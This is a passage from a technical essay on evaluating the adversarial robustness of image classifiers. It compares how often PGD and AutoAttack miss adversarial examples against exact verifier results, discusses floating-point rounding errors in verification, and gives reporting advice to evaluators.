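In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks they built to behave differently depending on the precision, batch size or software used to run them. If such a network behaves well in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit, a certificate based on its 64-bit behaviour gives no guarantee to someone running it in 32-bit. Batch size, the number of images processed at once, can matter because software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee has to cover what the deployed network computes,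 so correct bounds on the ideal network's output aren't enough.

### Proofs that account for rounding

Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger ball than the one claimed guarantees nothing, because rounding errors have no fixed size. Verifying with ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.0999, for example, would probably remove most borderline errors on ordinary networks, but it would be useless for the network by Zombori and colleagues.

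A solver that uses exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it would probably be slow, and its proofs would still apply only to a network computed without rounding. Alternatively, a solver could round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its intervals always contain the true value. Jin and colleagues used this method on random linear classifiers, and the success rate of their attack fell from as much as 50% to zero. They didn't test it on neural networks. For a network, the bounds must also cover rounding in the software that runs it, so a new convolution routine can invalidate the proof.

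Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to allow for this. The method takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the certificates that the PGD search had shown to be false. But it is incomplete, and it handles only the l2 norm and networks without convolutions, so it can't replace the exact results for MNIST.

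Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. One of them, ESBMC, gave no wrong answers in its basic configuration, but it settled only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, got 371 right and 121 wrong.

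The network can also be changed so that rounding stops mattering. Suppose every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every unit's output is a multiple of another. Each weighted sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Networks with such restricted values are called quantised, and Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate their exact bit-level arithmetic into a MIP in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. The resulting proof applies to the network that actually runs, but quantising changes the network, so its adversarial error may differ from the original's.

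### Missed images close to ε

None of these objections undermines the finding that PGD misses adversarial examples. If running the network on the verifier's adversarial example confirms that the network misclassifies it, the image is vulnerable, whatever errors the solver made. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example if its attack on that image failed.

The claim that the remaining images are robust is weaker because it depends on certificates, which could be false. If a certified image has an adversarial example and PGD found none, then PGD missed that image too. The replayed examples therefore give a firm minimum for the number of images PGD missed, and false certificates could only raise the true number.

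Rounding should affect very few images in an ordinary test. The small certified network has 249 vulnerable images at ε = 0.1. Suppose that this number grows in proportion to ε^2.5, as the results of Gowal and colleagues roughly suggest for another network, and that rounding and tolerances can change the answer only when the minimum distortion is within 0.00001 of ε. On average, about 0.12 of the 10,000 test images would then fall in that range, compared with the 27 that PGD missed. Even a range ten times as wide would contain about one image.

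PGD's misses cluster near ε, but rounding could matter only in the 0.00001 just below it. For an attack that overshoots by 4%, the band of missed images is about 400 times as wide as that, so nearly all the missed images should have margins far enough below zero to survive replay.

The estimate assumes that minimum distortions are spread smoothly around ε, but certified training at exactly that radius could leave many of them just beyond it. Zombori and colleagues provide a more direct check, since they also ran MIPVerify on the original network with small random changes to its weights. With changes of up to one part in a million, more than ten times the relative rounding error of a single 32-bit operation, the result was the same for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the adversarial error moved from 4.38% to 4.37%, a net difference of one image. Few if any images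 on this network can therefore be close enough to the threshold for ordinary rounding to matter. This test would not reveal a bug that affected every run in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues verified two CIFAR-10 networks again with α,β-CROWN, and for both networks the new error figures lie inside the ranges that Tjeng and colleagues had found with MIPVerify. If MIPVerify had issued many false certificates, the new figures would probably have exceeded the earlier maximums. But these comparisons use only totals, so a few errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

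Researchers should publish every adversarial example at full precision, along with its distance from the original image and its margin when run through the actual network. They should also state the software, hardware, precision and batch size used for that run, and the solver's version and tolerances. If the network doesn't misclassify an example in that run, they should count the image as unresolved, because the ball around the image may still contain another adversarial example. Such failures would be rarer if the solver searched for the lowest margin instead of stopping at the first negative one.

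The study should record the verifier's lower bound on the margin for each certified image, so that readers can see how many certificates depend on a bound of 0.000001 and how many on 0.1. Repeating the verification at slightly smaller and larger radii would show whether the error rate changes abruptly near ε. It is also worth running a strong attack on the certified images, because a single success would show that a certificate is false.

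## What do gaps on small networks say about PGD scores on large ones?

PGD scores probably overstate the robustness of large networks too, but the results on small networks don't show by how much. For the networks at the top of today's robustness rankings, verifiers can't determine whether most test images have adversarial examples, so nobody knows how many the attacks miss. An estimate has to come either from small networks, which differ from large ones in several ways, or from stronger attacks on the large networks.

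### Reasons to trust an attack's score

On average, the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at close to the minimum distance, which Carlini and colleagues took as support for the claim that first-order attacks are universal. They found no sign that adversarial training had taught their network to resist only the attack it trained on, since the Carlini-Wagner attack overshot the minimum distance by about the same amount with and without adversarial training. They add that these results hold only for the networks and images they tested.

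Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack with a predictable error would be as good as an exact method for many purposes. If it always overestimated the minimum distortion by 10%, for example, a simple correction would give the right answer. They also propose running an attack on every image a classifier receives and flagging the image if the attack succeeds. This needn't take much computation. A faster version of their attack pool ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer and overestimated the minimum distortion by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, which is about as accurate as the slow version.

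But a correction fitted to one network could be badly wrong for another, because the pool's average overshoot ranged from 0.26% to 8.76% across the 18 networks. Fitting the correction to a large network would require exact distances that nobody can compute.

### Reasons for caution

An attack that does well at one radius may do much worse at a larger one. In exact tests by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images on the network for ε = 0.1 and 43% on the one for ε = 0.4.

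Training can also hide adversarial examples from PGD. Zhou and colleagues did this on purpose, but it might also happen by accident. A researcher who tries many variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best PGD score will favour robust variants, but also variants whose adversarial examples PGD misses.

Restarts don't protect against this. Evaluators often add restarts until the score stops falling, then conclude that the attack has found nearly everything it can. But when Wang and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starts on two vulnerable images, it found no adversarial example for either.

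### From small networks to large ones

The verified networks, and the attacks that researchers ran on them, differ from current evaluations of large networks in at least six ways:

| Difference | Likely effect on the gap for large networks |
|---|---|
| Verified networks tend to have few unstable ReLUs | Unknown |
| Many had certified training, while most large robust networks have adversarial training | Larger |
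| Solvers left the hardest images unresolved | Larger |
| Most tests used MNIST, or CIFAR-10 at a small radius | Smaller than on MNIST, perhaps larger than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
| Many of the PGD attacks were weak | Smaller |
| Large networks have more inputs, layers and weights | Unknown |

**Unstable ReLUs.** In the five tests where Tjeng and colleagues settled every image, the networks averaged between 55 and 173 unstable ReLUs per image. In the other six, the averages were all close to 300 or higher. The complete results therefore come only from networks with few unstable ReLUs. Having fewer should in theory help PGD, since the margin has fewer bends, but the shares of vulnerable images that PGD missed don't follow that pattern. It missed 43% on the small network for ε = 0.4, which averaged 173 unstable ReLUs, and about a fifth on the residual network, which averaged 1,906.

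The number of unstable ReLUs can also be sensitive to the radius. On the small certified network trained for ε = 0.1, it rises sharply once the radius passes 0.102, though two other networks showed no such jump. A network may be easy to verify at the radius it was trained for and much harder just beyond it, so the published results are weak evidence about the same network at other radii.

The evidence that adversarial training widens the gap is fairly consistent but not well controlled. Marro and Lombardi found a larger overshoot after PGD training than after ordinary training in all six of their designs. The largest gaps on MNIST, where PGD missed two-thirds of the vulnerable images, also came from PGD-trained networks.

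Some unresolved images may be ones where PGD missed an adversarial example, so the number of misses found is a lower bound. This undercounting is greatest on the networks that most resemble large ones. Zhang and colleagues resolved all but one image on two networks with certified training, but left hundreds unresolved on some adversarially trained networks.

**Dataset and radius.** *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks, gives the standard radii as 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradient-based attacks seem to have more trouble on MNIST. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released, each PGD version reduced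 accuracy to 90.57%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 88.50%. Each PGD version therefore missed at least a fifth of the vulnerable images. On a CIFAR-10 network from the same group, the better PGD version reduced accuracy to 44.28% and all four attacks reduced it to 44.04%, so that version missed less than 1% of the images that the four attacks broke. All four attacks might miss some of the same vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, but the contrast with MNIST is still large.

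The number of vulnerable images may also rise less steeply with the radius on CIFAR-10, which would leave fewer of them just inside the ball, where attacks tend to fail. When Croce and Hein doubled the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of images they could break rose by a factor of 1.7, from 50% to 86%. On the interval-trained MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues, doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the maximum share of vulnerable images by a factor of 4.7. An attack whose perturbations were always 4% larger than the smallest that would work would miss about 3% of the vulnerable images at the CIFAR-10 growth rate and 9% at the MNIST rate. However, the CIFAR-10 classifier wasn't very robust, and more robust ones may behave more like the MNIST network.

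Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were verified at a radius of only 2/255. PGD tends to miss more adversarial examples as the radius grows, so the gaps on these networks may underestimate the gaps at 8/255.

On the small CIFAR-10 network of Tjeng and colleagues, the original PGD attack missed 162 of 1,071 vulnerable images, and the later, stronger attacks missed none. Gaps measured with older attacks therefore probably overstate how many vulnerable images a careful evaluation misses today. They may be a fair guide to how many are missed in papers that still use one short PGD run.

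Having more weights doesn't seem to remove the gap. One of the MNIST networks that Wang and colleagues attacked has 18 million weights, far more than any of the verified MNIST networks, and PGD still missed at least 22% of its vulnerable images. On a network with 0.7 million weights, PGD missed at least 30%. Both results are for MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, so they don't show what happens with more pixels. An ImageNet classifier typically takes about 150,000 input values instead of 784. That gives PGD more ways to lower the margin, but it may also make a narrow basin of attraction harder to hit by chance.

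The effects in the table can't be combined into a correction factor, because nobody has measured most of them separately and they don't all act in the same direction. Applying a missed share of 11% or 43% to a large network would be guesswork.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The attack problem is NP-complete, but this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that PGD misses many adversarial examples on large networks. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof without considering how likely training is to produce them. On the networks that people train, PGD could find nearly all the adversarial examples or miss most of them.

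A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the training method. Marro and Lombardi point out that such results exist only in special cases. For example, there are fast exact attacks on classifiers trained on data with independent features, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are highly correlated.

Ordinary large classifiers are easy to attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to an accuracy below 10%. Such a low accuracy limits how many vulnerable images the attack can have missed. If a network classifies 80% of the images correctly without an attack and only 5% correctly under attack, the attack can have missed at most 5 of every 80 correctly classified images, regardless of theoretical results about hard cases.

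This limit is much less useful for robust networks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 87% of images are classified correctly and 44% remain so under attack, so the attack could in principle have missed half of the vulnerable images.

### Stronger attacks on large networks

A stronger attack can find some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed, without a verifier. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8, but the median was about 4 points for the 46 networks in the main table.

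AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%. The published attack therefore seems to have missed at least 7% of the vulnerable images, a smaller share than PGD missed in any of the exact tests on small networks. The true share could be higher, because AutoAttack may also have missed some images.

Many of the largest drops came from a problem with the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class. If the network's probability for that class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops moving. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the AutoAttack version of PGD with this loss, but 41.16% under the version with a different loss. That second loss compares the true class's score with a wrong one's and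 divides by the spread of the highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

Improving PGD's step sizes strengthened the attack less than improving its loss. AutoAttack halves the step size when progress slows, then continues from the best point so far. Across 43 networks, this lowered average robust accuracy by one to two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by more than four. But the choice of loss made almost no difference on the public MNIST network, which is another reason not to assume that PGD fails in the same way on every network.

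Two MNIST networks with certified training show how much AutoAttack itself can miss. Both have a proven minimum robust accuracy at ε = 0.3:

| Network | Published attack | AutoAttack | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 93.88% | 92.83% | 91.95% |
| A later certified method | 96.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |

The first appears to be the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues, since its ordinary accuracy and PGD score match theirs. Their attack could have missed from none to 30% of the network's vulnerable images, and AutoAttack's results show that it missed at least 19%. On the second network, the published attack missed more than half of the vulnerable images. AutoAttack missed at most 14% on either network.

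AutoAttack missed at least 50 vulnerable images on the public MNIST network. The best attack on that network's leaderboard reduced accuracy to 88.00%, half a point below AutoAttack's result. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack has since become the usual standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score networks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench covers 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that it also lists the best known result for each defence, which may come from another attack.

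Measured robust accuracy can still drop a lot when researchers use AutoAttack instead of PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a fast form of adversarial training on a large CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The network's ordinary accuracy was about 80%, so PGD missed at least 24% of the vulnerable images. This result covers only one training method, but it shows that PGD's miss rate on a large network can be similar to its miss rates on the small ones.

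### Comparing defences

PGD scores that are too optimistic can still rank defences correctly if PGD misses similar numbers of images on each network. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, the numbers often differed. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, PGD gave the larger convolutional network with certified training an error of 19.70% and the smaller one 22.70%, a lead of 3.0 points. The verifier found errors of 24.12–24.19% and 25.79%, so the true lead is only about 1.6 points. Nearly half of the apparent lead arose because PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images on the larger network.

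At ε = 0.1, the errors of two small convolutional networks under PGD differed by only one image, with 4.10% for the network trained with PGD and 4.11% for the one with certified training. The verifier gave an exact error of 4.38% for the certified network but only a range of 4.21% to 7.21% for the other, because it left 300 images unresolved. If more than 17 of those 300 are vulnerable, the certified network is more robust. Its error could be as much as 2.8 points lower than the other network's or as much as 0.17 points higher.

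PGD scores from different papers can rank two networks in the wrong order. At ε = 0.2, Xiao and colleagues reported a PGD error of 6.86% for their easily verified MNIST network, slightly better than the 6.93% that Gowal and colleagues reported for a network with linear-program training. But the first network's true error is at least 10.02%, and the second's is at most 7.27%. The two groups used different attacks, so testing both networks with the same attack might have avoided the mistake.

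AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences much more on larger networks. Croce and Hein list 25 defences for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The one with the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, fell to 36.45% under AutoAttack and dropped to seventeenth. The network of Mądry and colleagues rose from seventeenth to tenth, even though its score also fell.

The choice of attack can also affect conclusions about training methods. *Beyond Accuracy* used a combination of PGD and the fast gradient sign method as its main test, partly because AutoAttack left too little accuracy on ordinary networks to compare them. In two training setups, this weaker test showed an improvement in robustness and AutoAttack showed none, though the differences weren't statistically significant and could be noise.

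### What an evaluator can do

Evaluators should report enough detail for others to judge the attack: the norm and radius, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, the rule for step sizes, whether the attack tried each wrong label, and which images it covered. Tjeng and colleagues give the radius for each of their PGD tests but not the number of steps or the step size, so readers can't tell how strong the attack was. Writing "at most 51%" instead of "51%" for a robust accuracy measured by an attack would also help.

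Even small changes to a standard test matter when defences have similar scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack without one of its four attacks, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and reported accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. The weaker attack may explain the difference, but so might the choice of images, since using a random quarter of the test set typically shifts a score of around 70% by 0.8 points.

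It also helps to run attacks that work in different ways and count how many new images each one breaks. If a gradient-free attack breaks many images that PGD couldn't, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automated check for this problem that flagged 11 of 12 setups known to obstruct gradients. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%. A network that passes such a check can still have adversarial examples that PGD misses for other reasons.

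Carlini and colleagues recommend applying a new defence to a network small enough to verify. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, so verification should reveal the failure. This is plausible for defences that only obstruct gradients. But a defence can work on MNIST and fail on photographs, because most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white and small changes to them are easier to ignore. A bad result on the small network is therefore more informative than a good one. Verifying networks of several sizes would be better still, because it would show whether the gap widens with size.

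If a verifier can reach a definite result for some images on the full network, the evaluator should run it on a random sample of the images that survived every attack. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 test images survive, and the verifier is run on 200 of them. It finds adversarial examples for 2, certifies 150 and leaves 48 unresolved, so between 1% and 25% of the sampled survivors are vulnerable. If the sample is representative, the network's robust accuracy is between 37.5% and 49.5%, compared with the 50% measured by the attacks alone. If the evaluator instead sampled 300 images and the verifier certified them all, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the survivors are vulnerable.

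The sample has to be random, because choosing images that are easy to certify would make the attack look better than it is, and choosing only hard ones could make it look worse. If the verifier can't reach a result for enough images at the intended radius, the evaluator can compare its results with the attack's at a smaller radius. That would measure the attack's misses on the real network, though it would probably underestimate them at the full radius.
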